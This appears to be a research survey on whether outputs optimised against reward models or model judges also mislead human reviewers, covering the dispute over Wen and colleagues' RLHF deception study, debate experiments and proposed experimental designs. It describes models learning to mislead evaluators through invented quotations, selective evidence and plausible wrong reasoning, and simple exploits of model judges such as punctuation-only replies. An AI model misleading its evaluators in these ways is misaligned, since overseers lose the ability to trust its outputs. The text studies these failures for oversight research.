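Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, but became suspicious when they reran one of them. Their trained reading models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The untrained model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B on 88.5% of questions. A model that understood the passages would not answer this way, so they examined what the models had been able to read.

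| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward was based on | Question, options and argument, without the passage | Question, options and argument, without the passage | The two easiest tests |
| What the model saw in training | The opening of the passage, under a limit of 482 tokens | The opening of the passage, under a limit of 482 tokens | Up to 384 tokens of the problem |
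| Critics' corrected rerun | None | Yes, without human judges | None |

The most serious fault is that the task-specific reward model was not given the story, either when it learned from human verdicts or when it scored the model in training. Without the story, it could not check whether an argument about it was true. It could only reward arguments that resembled ones people had approved before.

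The code similarly limited the input to the model being trained. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens at once, about 8.5 times that limit. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of them did not. The estimate depends on GPT-4o's judgement, but a high figure is to be expected because the limit was far below the length of a typical passage.

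A model in this position usually has to guess the answer, so it can reliably raise its score only by arguing more convincingly. The invented quotations and statistics therefore look less like a spontaneous discovery than the only strategy it had left.

The complaint about the programming experiment is milder. The 384-token limit cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions, so the model sometimes received only part of the problem. Its programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code and could be another reason the trained model's programs were hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programs.

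### What the rerun showed

Chandna and colleagues retrained only the reading model, using the general reward model. With roughly the original settings, the proxy's score rose while correctness fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes made together, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

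This is good evidence that training on human preferences did not have to produce the flat accuracy in the original. When the model and the judge can both read the story, answering correctly becomes a good way to earn approval.

Nobody showed the rerun's outputs to human judges, so the rerun is not evidence that people would catch the answers that were still wrong. Suppose a model gets 51 of 100 questions wrong before training and people accept 45% of those wrong answers, or 23. After training, it gets 28 wrong and people accept 70% of them, or 20. The model is much more accurate and people accept slightly fewer wrong answers in total, but each wrong answer is far more likely to fool its reader. The rerun is compatible with that outcome and also with a fall in the share of wrong answers that people accept.

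Another run complicates the critics' own explanation. They kept the new model and the new prompts but again withheld information by cutting the stories short and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected. But correctness no longer fell as the proxy's score rose, so the run did not show reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not want) as the critics had defined it.

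Chandna and colleagues conclude in their summary that the reward hacking in the original study was entirely due to the missing information. This run does not support so strong a claim, because the information was missing and the hacking still did not appear. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed, but Chandna and colleagues had a small academic computing budget and did not test those two changes separately. They reasonably take the result as a sign that the original finding is fragile, though their definition of reward hacking is stricter than the original claim. Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rose out of proportion to correctness, which can happen when correctness stays level.

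### The reply, and the critics' answer

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was not a mistake. Flaws in the reward models were part of the design, they said, because people who review long documents also work with limited information. A person with little time cannot check every claim against a long article, and the human judges in the earlier project that supplied the verdicts had not seen the whole story either. In a longer written reply, they described the work as a "model organism", a fault that researchers produce under controlled conditions to study it. They had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and they pointed out that popular training software often cuts off long inputs.

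The critics answered that judges in the earlier project had help that the reward model lacked. Some heard arguments for both sides, and a tool confirmed whether quotations came from the story. Without such aids, a judge cannot tell an invented quotation from a real one. Chandna and colleagues also objected that the paper did not disclose these features of the setup. That is not quite right, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table gives no explanation, and the main text describes the training as "standard, innocuous practices", which is hard to reconcile with a later defence that the flaws were deliberate.

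The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising a model for human feedback gives it an incentive to mislead people. They write that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions, and they consider it a plausible risk for future models. But they dispute that this experiment measures how strong the effect is under ordinary training, and they think its numbers are probably much too high.

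### Which numbers survive

All three increases in false acceptance still count as evidence that people were fooled. Cutting off the model's input changed what it wrote, but people could see the full passage and judged the same questions under the same conditions before and after training. The habit of answering with one letter does not undermine the comparison either, because within the set of shared errors both versions had picked the same wrong option. The remaining doubts are ordinary ones about sample size and about having ten people judge the programs.

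The missing passage even makes the reading results more informative about transfer, because arguments that had succeeded only against a reward model without the text also succeeded against people who had the text but little time to read it. This suggests that a source document gives limited protection when the reader cannot search it properly.

The reading results are weak evidence about ordinary training, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them. The figures of 24.1 and 23.5 points describe what happens when neither the writer nor the automatic judge has the evidence. That happens in practice, for instance when a document is too long for a model to process, but it is a special case. The original paper also reports that the reading model became more accurate when the reward was true correctness, which fits poorly with the idea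 that the model had nothing to learn from its shortened passages. If it had the same shortened passages in that run, some improvement was possible, and a better-informed reward would have encouraged it.

The programming result holds up better. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and developers do judge programs by running tests that cover too little. The 18.3-point increase is therefore reasonable evidence of what can happen when the tests are few and easy. It is weaker evidence about standard RLHF, because the reward did not come from a model trained on human ratings. Wen and colleagues had also chosen two easy tests because their judges tested programs that way.

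Automatic tests do not always closely match human ones. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It reports a kappa of only 0.07 between model-written tests and tests by expert programmers, against 0.77 between junior and expert programmers. A program optimised to pass tests that differ so much from a person's might not get past that person as easily, though nobody seems to have tried this with human judges.

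### No repeat with human judges

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the human study, with or without the corrections. The nearest evidence covers only parts of the claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common in the same responses. On a set of political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. This is consistent with the idea that training can raise approval while lowering honesty. However, the paper measures ratings and style, not how often people accept a wrong answer that they have the means to check.

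*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the paper by Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result and relies on one of its less prominent findings. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect output with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing on the models trained with a proxy reward. The plan for the 2026 study was to interpret any failure of its own probe in light of that result.

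The critique suggests that the probe might fail because, while a model trained to insert a flaw on command may carry some internal sign that it is doing so, a model that has seen only part of a problem may carry no sign that its answer is wrong. If so, a reviewer could not rely on signs of deception to catch such answers and would have to check the answers themselves.

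## The same misleading answers shown to people and to model judges

In several experiments, people and model judges evaluated the same outputs. The model judges here are general-purpose language models that researchers ask for a verdict. Most of the outputs were ordinary mistakes or edited text, so few of these experiments test attacks in the strict sense. They still suggest which mistakes people share with model judges, because some outputs exploit a quirk of the model that any reader would notice, some exploit a shortcut that people may also take, and others contain an error that is hard for anyone to find.

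### Replies that only a machine would accept

Some model judges accept replies that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that replies containing only punctuation could push GPT-4o's false acceptance rate as high as 35%. For large open models from the Llama and Qwen families, the rate reached 60% to 90% when the reply was only a stock opening phrase. It is safe to assume, though it remains an assumption, that people would reject such replies, since they give no answer to agree with.

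Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, showed 19 students and three small commercial models the same 40 answers to competition maths problems. In one condition, the judges saw only the problem and the final answer, and the models had to reply yes or no at once. The models were right 55% of the time and the students 83.6%.

The models' low score is partly a result of the study's design, because Zhu and colleagues chose the answers so that models replying immediately would misjudge about half of them. The students' score is therefore more informative. Even if all the students' errors fell on the half that misled the models, the students would have judged about two thirds of that half correctly, so they did not repeat most of the models' mistakes.

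When the models could write brief working before answering, their accuracy rose to 85% and their agreement with the students, measured by kappa, rose from 0.07 to 0.48. An attack on a model that has to answer at once may succeed only because the model does no working. If so, the attack should fail against a person who does some working.

The students were good judges working in fairly relaxed conditions. They had passed a test on similar answers, and their pay depended partly on their accuracy, though they could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each item had a four-minute limit, with a warning at three minutes. The average session took 27 minutes for 17 items, or about a minute and a half each, so most students probably didn't need the full time.

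### Shortcuts that people and models may share

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in people and model judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists preferences for longer answers, appeals to authority and majority opinion among the known biases of model judges. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators took an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested both people and models and found both vulnerable, to differing degrees, to features such as false authority and attractive formatting.

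Lay readers can miss serious errors even when no one has tried to hide them. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers compared answers for accuracy, and the results were reported as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Short correct answers scored 963, and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. At those ratings, the correct answer would win only about 51% of direct comparisons. Experts were much better at finding the errors, though they missed some.

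Experts can also catch errors that a model judge misses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an examining committee and GPT-4o marked the same model-written answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. They gave similar marks for language and style. But GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal weaknesses that the committee found, gave higher marks throughout, and barely distinguished the best answers from much worse ones. Fluent writing may hide errors from a model judge and a lay reader, but not from a specialist marking an exam.

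People and models can have similar tastes without accepting the same texts. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini picked out generated news-like texts that seemed credible and worth sharing. People rated the texts it accepted only 0.29 points more trustworthy, on a five-point scale, than those it rejected.

This is evidence that people and the model judge have slightly similar preferences, but it is only weak evidence about deception. Of the 150 accepted texts that Kanaan and colleagues had checked, 114 were true, 28 were unverifiable, 8 were misleading and none was verifiably false. Format also strongly affected the model judge's decisions. For the same topic and event, it accepted 90% of texts written as third-person reports but only 45% of those that gave the reader instructions.

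Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of style on model judges by having a model rewrite solutions to school word problems in a professional tone, keeping every step and the final answer. Among wrong answers that the judges had already accepted without seeing any explanation, the rewrite raised false acceptance of one small model's solutions from about 44% to 62%. Making the solutions more concise had almost the same effect, so length cannot be the cause. The rise was smaller for two other models' solutions, and on harder problems the professional rewrite made the first model's errors slightly easier to catch. The figures come from a fraction of 200 questions. No person judged the rewrites, so it is unknown whether they would also mislead a hurried reader.

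Invented evidence seems more likely to fool both people and model judges. One of the human judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task believed made-up statistics. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that their model judge at first believed invented quotations as readily as real ones, even though a tool had marked which were real. Stricter instructions largely fixed this. The two experiments used different texts, so they show that both kinds of judge can make this mistake, but not how often the same invention fools both.

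### Errors inside sound-looking working

A wrong solution can also be hard to reject because most of it is right. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their test with the full explanation shown, the students were right 80.9% of the time and the models 84.8%. The students did slightly worse than with the final answer alone, but a difference of under 3 points could easily be chance with about 150 judgements in each condition.

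Kappa was about 0.50, but much of that agreement comes from both groups usually being right. If the students and the models made their mistakes independently, and as often on right answers as on wrong ones, kappa would be about 0.43 and both would be wrong in about 3% of cases. The measured kappa implies that both were wrong in nearly 5%. The excess is small and could be due to chance or to a few problems that everybody found difficult. Zhu and colleagues also report the students' overall accuracy but not their false acceptance rate, and the errors were ordinary ones.

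*DecepChain* (2025) reports that reasoning designed to be plausible but wrong won trust among people with a 30-second limit and among five others who had three minutes.

### Arguments chosen to persuade a model

Khan and colleagues came closest to a direct test of transfer because they selected arguments for their effect on a model judge and then showed them to people. The arguments were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Judges saw a question and two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, but not the story.

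The researchers chose questions that were hard to answer without careful reading. Earlier, everyone who read the story without a time limit had answered them correctly, but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds with it had.

GPT-4-Turbo, which had access to the story, argued over three rounds in two formats. In one, it was the judge's only adviser and defended the correct answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The judge did not know which it was defending. In the other, two copies debated, each defending a different answer. The researchers capped both formats at 900 words in total. A tool showed judges which quotations really came from the story.

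For each argument, whether it defended a right or a wrong answer, the model wrote 16 versions. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which played the judge and had not seen the story, estimated how likely it was to choose the answer each version defended. The researchers kept the version with the highest estimate. This is much lighter optimisation than the sneaky prover's thousands of training steps, but the logic is the same, because the selection depended on a model's approval and ignored the truth.

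Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers had recruited 30 and dropped those who often disagreed with the others or explained their verdicts poorly. The researchers do not mention a time limit. Across the whole project, people spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each, so these readers were not hurried, but they were at a disadvantage because they did not have the story.

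| What the judge saw | People's accuracy | Model judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser's argument | 78% | 54% |
| A debate between two models | 88% | 76% |

The figures for a lone adviser are averages over right and wrong advisers, so they don't give the false acceptance rate, but they do limit what it could be. Even if people always followed correct advisers, they must have rejected wrong ones at least 56% of the time to average 78%, so their false acceptance rate was at most 44%. If neither people nor the model judge did better with wrong advisers than with right ones, the rate was at least 22% for people and at least 46% for the model. So wrong advisers misled people fairly often, but less often than they misled the model.

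It is unclear how much of this was due to the selection, because the main human test had no comparison with unselected arguments from the same model for the same wrong answers. Khan and colleagues varied the selection with model judges. As they chose each argument from more versions, persuasiveness rose more for advisers defending wrong answers than for those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. With people, they varied the amount of selection only in smaller experiments that also changed the questions, and often the models or the instructions.

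One of those experiments suggests that a debater's persuasiveness to model judges only roughly predicts its persuasiveness to people. When model judges ranked the debaters in a tournament, GPT-4-Turbo scored 141 Elo points, Claude 2.1 scored 79 and GPT-3.5 scored −60. Those ratings imply that a model judge would side with GPT-4-Turbo over Claude in about 59% of debates, and with Claude over GPT-3.5 in about 69%. People also found GPT-4-Turbo the most persuasive adviser. But Claude and GPT-3.5 had very similar results with people, even though the model judges had rated them further apart than GPT-4-Turbo and Claude. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

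Model judges also differ from one another. When GPT-4-Turbo selected Claude's arguments from 16 versions, Claude ranked fourth of 20 debaters with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but seventh with Claude as the judge and eighth with GPT-3.5. Part of the gain seems to have been specific to the judge that selected the arguments.

In 74% of the cases where people judged wrongly after hearing one adviser, they had failed to get the key evidence from it. The adviser typically quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. Only 14% of the mistakes involved trusting an adviser that had offered no plausible evidence. (Some mistakes had more than one cause.) The word limits and the quotation tool had made it harder for advisers to pad their arguments or invent evidence, but they could still omit evidence, which is hard for any judge, human or machine, to detect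 without the source. People's errors here are therefore poor evidence that they share a quirk with GPT-4-Turbo.

### Why a second speaker changes the result

Debate partly protects the judge against omissions, because the opponent has read the story and can quote what the other side left out. Compared with a lone adviser, debate cut people's error rate from 22% to 12% and the model judge's from 46% to 24%.

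An argument that misleads a reader on its own may fail when someone rebuts it, so a false acceptance rate measured on single outputs does not measure how often the same outputs would succeed in a debate. Their success in a debate also depends on the quality of the rebuttal. In two thirds of the debates that people judged wrongly, the model defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly.

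Wrong arguments selected to persuade a model may still work on people despite the improvement, because the opponent's arguments had been selected in the same way. In tests with model judges, the judge was more accurate when the debaters on both sides were more persuasive. The selection seems to have helped the correct answer more when both sides argued, but the wrong answer more when only one side spoke.

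People judged no more or less accurately when they could question the debaters, despite the theoretical case for verifiers that can ask follow-up questions. It is also unclear whether a hurried person could benefit from debate, because reading 900 words at 250 words a minute takes more than three and a half minutes, longer than the judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task had for each answer.

Newer model judges show the same contrast between a single adviser and a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a small Qwen model assessed claims about Covid and the climate. Their accuracy improved when a single adviser argued correctly and fell sharply when the adviser argued wrongly. Debate gave steadier results.

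### Which kinds of attack carry over

Empty replies and other surface quirks are very unlikely to fool people, though researchers have mostly assumed this rather than tested it. The early sneaky solutions, which each contain several arithmetic errors, probably wouldn't fool people either. A quick human check or a better model judge should work against these attacks.

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, where the automatic reward copied people's verdicts and testing habits, attacks that exploited shared shortcuts also fooled people. There is less evidence for judges that have not learned from people, and a small pilot by Kirchner and colleagues found no significant effect from training for convincingness alone. People and models are both swayed by references, polish and fluent structure, but none of the recent studies optimised those features against a model judge and then measured the effect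 on people under a time limit with a matched control.

Subtle errors and selective evidence can mislead both people and model judges, even if the two share no weakness. No one has tested how much harder these faults become for people to find when answers are optimised against a model. The lone advisers misled people who were in no hurry, but there were no unselected arguments for comparison, so it is unclear how many of those people would have been misled anyway.

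## What the studies share, and what a sound test would need

The missing comparison in Khan and colleagues' work is one of several gaps in this research. The table lists the main experiments in which people judged material optimised to pass automated evaluation.

| Experiment | Judge attacked | Material | People | Time allowed | Control | Main result | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
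| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten image networks | Altered photographs | 38 | 63–71 milliseconds | The same pattern, upside down | More errors than on the control | Only an informal check of long viewing |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, untimed test | Image networks | Altered cats and dogs | 50 | No limit | Control pictures | 13.5% errors against 8.9% | One pair of categories |
| Gaziv and colleagues | A robust image network | Altered animals | 119 | 200 milliseconds | Attacks of equal size from an ordinary network | About 90% of answers missed the original animal | The attack may change what the picture shows |
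| Kirchner and colleagues, pilot | A small verifier | Sneaky maths solutions | 10 | 60 seconds | No ordinary errors | Accuracy fell over the rounds | Everyone judged the rounds in the same order |
| Kirchner and colleagues, main study | None (helpful prover) | Maths solutions | 75 | 45 seconds | The starting model's solutions | Accuracy rose over the rounds | No sneaky solutions |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Two reward models | Answers with arguments | 35 | 3 minutes | The same wrong answers, argued before training | False acceptance up 24.1 and 23.5 points | Training cut the passages short |
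| Wen and colleagues, programs | The two easiest tests | Programs | 10 | 10 minutes | Wrong programs from before training | False acceptance up 18.3 points | Only ten judges |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Arguments about stories | 21 | No stated limit | No unselected arguments | 78% accuracy with a lone adviser | Effect of the selection unknown |

The experiments with close controls all found that the attack increased people's errors. But only the ten people in the pilot judged solutions from a prover rewarded for being wrong, and that test had the weakest design. Each of the text experiments also gave everyone the same amount of time, so none can show whether more time protects people.

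### Controls of the same length and topic

On some tasks, people accept many ordinary errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had not been trained to deceive, wrote the assertions. For each of 26 functions, the researchers chose one correct assertion and one incorrect one.

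One of these functions lists the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looks reasonable, but it raises an error on a correct result if a shared item appears twice in the first list. Programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Since they accepted about half of the ordinary errors, an attack on this task that fooled people half the time would have been no more effective than those errors.

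Comparing two assertions about the same function controls for topic but not for length, which can also affect whether people catch errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions, after planting a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. An experiment that compared long attacks with medium-length controls could therefore find a 23-point difference due to length alone.

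That pattern is shaky because there were only seven wrong answers, two or three at each length, so one odd question could have produced it. The researchers also grouped the answers by their existing length instead of writing each answer at three lengths. Still, an effect of length is plausible enough to be worth ruling out.

Extra length may be part of how an attack works, so matching for length could hide some of the attack's effect. A sensible test would use two sets of controls, the model's ordinary errors as it wrote them and the same errors rewritten to the attack's length. Comparing the attack with the unaltered errors shows how much worse off a reviewer is in practice, and comparing it with the rewritten errors shows how much of that harm remains once length is equal.

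Rewriting a text can itself change how people judge it, so a sound test also needs to check for this effect. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) showed people news items in their original form, paraphrased by GPT-4, or rewritten by GPT-4 to contain something false. People rated the originals and the paraphrases as equally accurate, so machine rewriting did not explain the lower ratings for the false versions.

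A sound test also needs to confirm that the answers labelled wrong are actually wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 proposed code changes, 55 of them labelled wrong. At a medium effort setting, Claude Opus accepted 47% of the 55. If a fifth of the "wrong" labels were mistaken, it would have accepted 36% of the changes that were truly wrong. Mistaken labels could distort a comparison between attacks and controls if they were more common in one group, so someone with plenty of time should check the labels in both groups.

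### Confusion and leniency

People may accept more wrong answers because the errors are harder to see, or because they have become readier to accept everything. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. It measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, called sensitivity or *d*′, separately from the judge's general leniency:

*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

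The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A judge who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *d*′ of 0.

In this invented example, a rater starts at the top row and could end up in either of the others.

| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy, if half are right | *d*′ |
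|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 30% | 80% | 1.81 |
| More lenient | 95% | 42% | 76.5% | 1.85 |
| More confused | 90% | 42% | 74% | 1.48 |

False acceptance rises by 12 points in both cases. The lenient rater distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as before but accepts answers more readily. The confused rater accepts right answers about as often as before but has more trouble spotting wrong ones. Accuracy falls in both cases, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change occurred. By the same measure, the programmers who judged assertions had a sensitivity of only about 0.62.

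Leniency and confusion also have different remedies. A warning or a change in pay might make a lenient rater stricter, but a confused rater who becomes stricter will also reject more correct answers.

Leniency is unlikely to explain most of the effect that Wen and colleagues found in programs, because people's approval of correct programs hardly changed while false acceptance rose by 18 points. Kirchner and colleagues published only accuracy for the pilot, so a change in leniency remains possible there.

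Mixing attacks, controls and right answers in random order prevents much of this problem, because people can't set a different standard for attacks if they don't know which answers are attacks. They might still relax their standard whenever an answer looks polished. To check for this, an experimenter should include right answers from both the attacking model and the original one, and see whether people have also become more willing to accept the attacking model's right answers.

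The formula assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Confidence ratings would help test this, as long as the pay scheme rewards honest reporting.

### Enough people and enough problems

Some people are easier to fool than others. If an attack's effect differs between raters with a standard deviation of *s* points, the 95% interval for the average effect extends this far on either side:

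*t* × *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of raters and *t* is a multiplier that shrinks slightly as *n* grows. If *s* is 10 points, the interval for ten raters is about ±7 points (2.26 × 10 / √10). For the 71 people whose results counted in the main study by Kirchner and colleagues, it would be about ±2.4 points.

This calculation ignores differences between problems, and adding raters does not average them out. Suppose the effect also varies between problems with a standard deviation of 30 points, because some problems are much easier to attack. With 71 raters and 50 problems, the interval widens to about 9 points either side, and doubling the number of raters barely narrows it. With 400 problems, the interval narrows to about 4 points either side.

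The analysis must allow for variation between people and between problems, or it will treat 200 verdicts from one person, or on one problem, as if they were independent. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) did this for news headlines in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, using a statistical model that let the tendency to answer "true" vary by person and by headline.

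### What happened when researchers varied the time

Sultan and colleagues asked 760 people to judge 32 headlines each, half of them false. Some had six seconds per headline and others had as long as they liked. The limit was mild, because people in a pilot had taken a median of 6.9 seconds without one. With the limit, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6% and sensitivity from 1.44 to 1.17, while leniency showed no reliable change.

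Accuracy dropped only slightly, but false acceptance rose by a larger proportion. The estimates imply that a typical person accepted about 13% of unfamiliar false headlines without the time limit and 18% with it. Acceptance of unfamiliar true headlines fell slightly, from about 63% to 60%.

Shevchenko and colleagues tested time pressure in daily life by sending 110 people three news items a day on their phones for two weeks. They limited reading to seven seconds on a random share of the items, but always let people take as long as they wanted to decide. The limit raised accuracy ratings for false items by about 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and had no clear effect on ratings for true ones. The gap between the ratings for true and false items shrank by about a quarter.

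This study comes closest to what is needed, because it randomly assigned both how much time people had and whether the text was true. But GPT-4 had received no feedback on whether its false items fooled anyone, and those items were compared with true news rather than ordinary errors. The result shows that haste makes false text more believable, but not whether this effect is larger for attacks than for ordinary errors.

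More time with a news headline helps only if the reader knows something relevant, whereas more time with a maths solution lets the reader redo the arithmetic. Time may therefore matter more for maths than these studies suggest.

Testing only two time limits may not be enough to show how time pressure affects judgment. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, people decided whether pairs of faces matched, with targets of one, two or four seconds. They did worst at one second, so a comparison of only two and four seconds could have missed the harm. They also exceeded the one-second target on about a quarter of trials, so experimenters should record how long people actually take as well as the limit they are given.

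AI reviewers' gains from more effort level off in a similar way, although a model's effort setting is only loosely comparable to a person's time. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, every model caught more wrong code changes with more effort, but most of Opus's gain came between low and medium effort. Assuming again that a fifth of the "wrong" labels were mistaken, Opus accepted 61% of truly wrong changes at low effort, 36% at medium and 33% at high.

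Comparable experiments on people who check maths or code are hard to find, and the slower group in *DecepChain* had only five people.

A sound test would need to assign time limits at random. Measuring how long people choose to spend is not enough, because people take longer on difficult items, which mixes the effect of time with the effect of difficulty. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, found that viewers tended to respond more slowly to attacked pictures than to the controls and also made more mistakes on them, but the extra time is unlikely to have caused the mistakes.

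### Crossing the attack with the clock

A sound test would combine two kinds of wrong answer, attacks and matched controls, with three time conditions. For school maths, the time limits might be 45 seconds, five minutes and none. Each person would work under one randomly chosen condition, so habits formed in a rush could not carry over to slower work. Everyone would see attacks, controls and right answers in random order, and no one would see the same problem twice.

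A sound test would need to measure how the gap in false acceptance between attacks and controls changes with the time limit. The table gives invented results, with the rate for attacks listed before the rate for controls.

| Pattern | 45 seconds | 5 minutes | No limit | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap stays | 40% / 25% | 32% / 17% | 27% / 12% | Time helps against all errors, but the attack still works |
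| The gap closes | 40% / 25% | 22% / 15% | 10% / 10% | The attack depends on haste, so more time is a remedy |
| The gap opens | 45% / 45% | 35% / 22% | 30% / 10% | Hurried people mostly guess, and the attack fools those who read carefully |
| There is no gap | 25% / 25% | 15% / 15% | 10% / 10% | The attack doesn't transfer at any speed |

An experiment with only a 45-second limit could not distinguish the first two patterns, and in the third it would lead researchers to conclude wrongly that there was no transfer. The third pattern would be the most worrying for anyone who relies on careful review, because extra time would remove most ordinary errors but not the ones caused by the attacks.

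Whether extra time narrows the gap between attacks and controls can depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose people accept 40% of attacks and 25% of controls when hurried, and 20% and 10% when not. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10. On the bell-curve scale used for *d*′, however, it is 0.42 when they are hurried and 0.44 when they are not, so the attack is about as effective either way, relative to ordinary errors. Experimenters should choose the measure before they see the results. Percentage points are more useful for predicting how many wrong answers will get through, and the bell-curve scale is better for testing whether time weakens the attack itself.

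Removing the time limit doesn't guarantee careful reading either. People stop when they feel sure, and a persuasive wrong answer may make them feel sure sooner. A test could therefore require some participants to keep each solution open for five minutes before answering. If the attack fooled people who were free to stop early but not those who had to wait, it would be working by making people stop too soon.

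The test would need many people and many hours of judging. With 71 people in each time condition and the same 10-point variation between people, the interval for a change in the gap between two conditions would be about 3.3 points either side, before allowing for differences between problems. Each person in the main study by Kirchner and colleagues made about 200 judgements, which could take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. Under that study's four-hour cap, a person could judge only 48 solutions at that speed, so the slower conditions would need about four times as many people to collect the same number of verdicts.

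### Who checks, with what help, and for what pay

Time may matter less to someone who knows the subject. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared judges of different ability, and the other text experiments in the table did not vary ability either. Shevchenko and colleagues found that people with more knowledge of the digital world rated false news as less accurate, but they measured that knowledge rather than assigning it, so something else about those people could explain the result. A sound test would use a crossed design, in which specialists and non-specialists judge the same items under the same time limits. If specialists catch in 45 seconds what others miss in five minutes, hiring specialists would help more than giving the current reviewers more time.

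Highlighting tools could save judges some of the time. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts from the question that it had used in its answer, and 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting cut the average checking time by nearly 25%, from about a minute to about 47 seconds, which suggests that a 45-second limit would cut many people short if they had no highlights. But the model that writes the answer also chooses the highlights, so a sneaky prover could draw attention to the sound parts of its working.

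Explanations carry a similar risk. Kaufman and Murali found that comments describing what an assertion did gave programmers no overall benefit. Programmers were less accurate with inaccurate or incomplete comments than with good ones, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of 5, against 3.99).

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision based on a set of documents. Having a chatbot from the start improved the essays of people with 10 minutes but made them worse for people with 30. Writing an essay is not the same as checking an answer, but this result is a good reason to test any checking aid under more than one time limit.

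Pay also varied between the experiments. Kirchner and colleagues paid people only for completing the work, while Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts. People paid only for completion have less reason to keep looking for an error, so pay could explain part of any difference between the two studies' results.

Real workplaces may have different incentives. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 41% of surveyed developers felt pressure to review code faster than before. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Such pressure would probably make reviewers more lenient as well as more hurried. If so, an experiment that paid only for accuracy would underestimate how many wrong answers reviewers let through at work.

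## Using error-writing models to train critics

A hurried reviewer can also use a critic, which is a model trained to point out errors in another model's output. Training a critic raises the same problem as reviewing, because somebody has to decide whether each critique is right. If the critic objects to line 14 of a program, the person scoring the critique has to understand line 14, and if the critic finds no errors, that person has to know whether the program contains any.

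Tampering, which means inserting a known error into an output, removes most of the work of checking critiques. Whoever inserts the error writes a note of where it is and why it is wrong, so a non-expert can check a critique against that note. The note doesn't help determine whether the critic's other complaints are real or invented.

### Summaries with a hidden flaw

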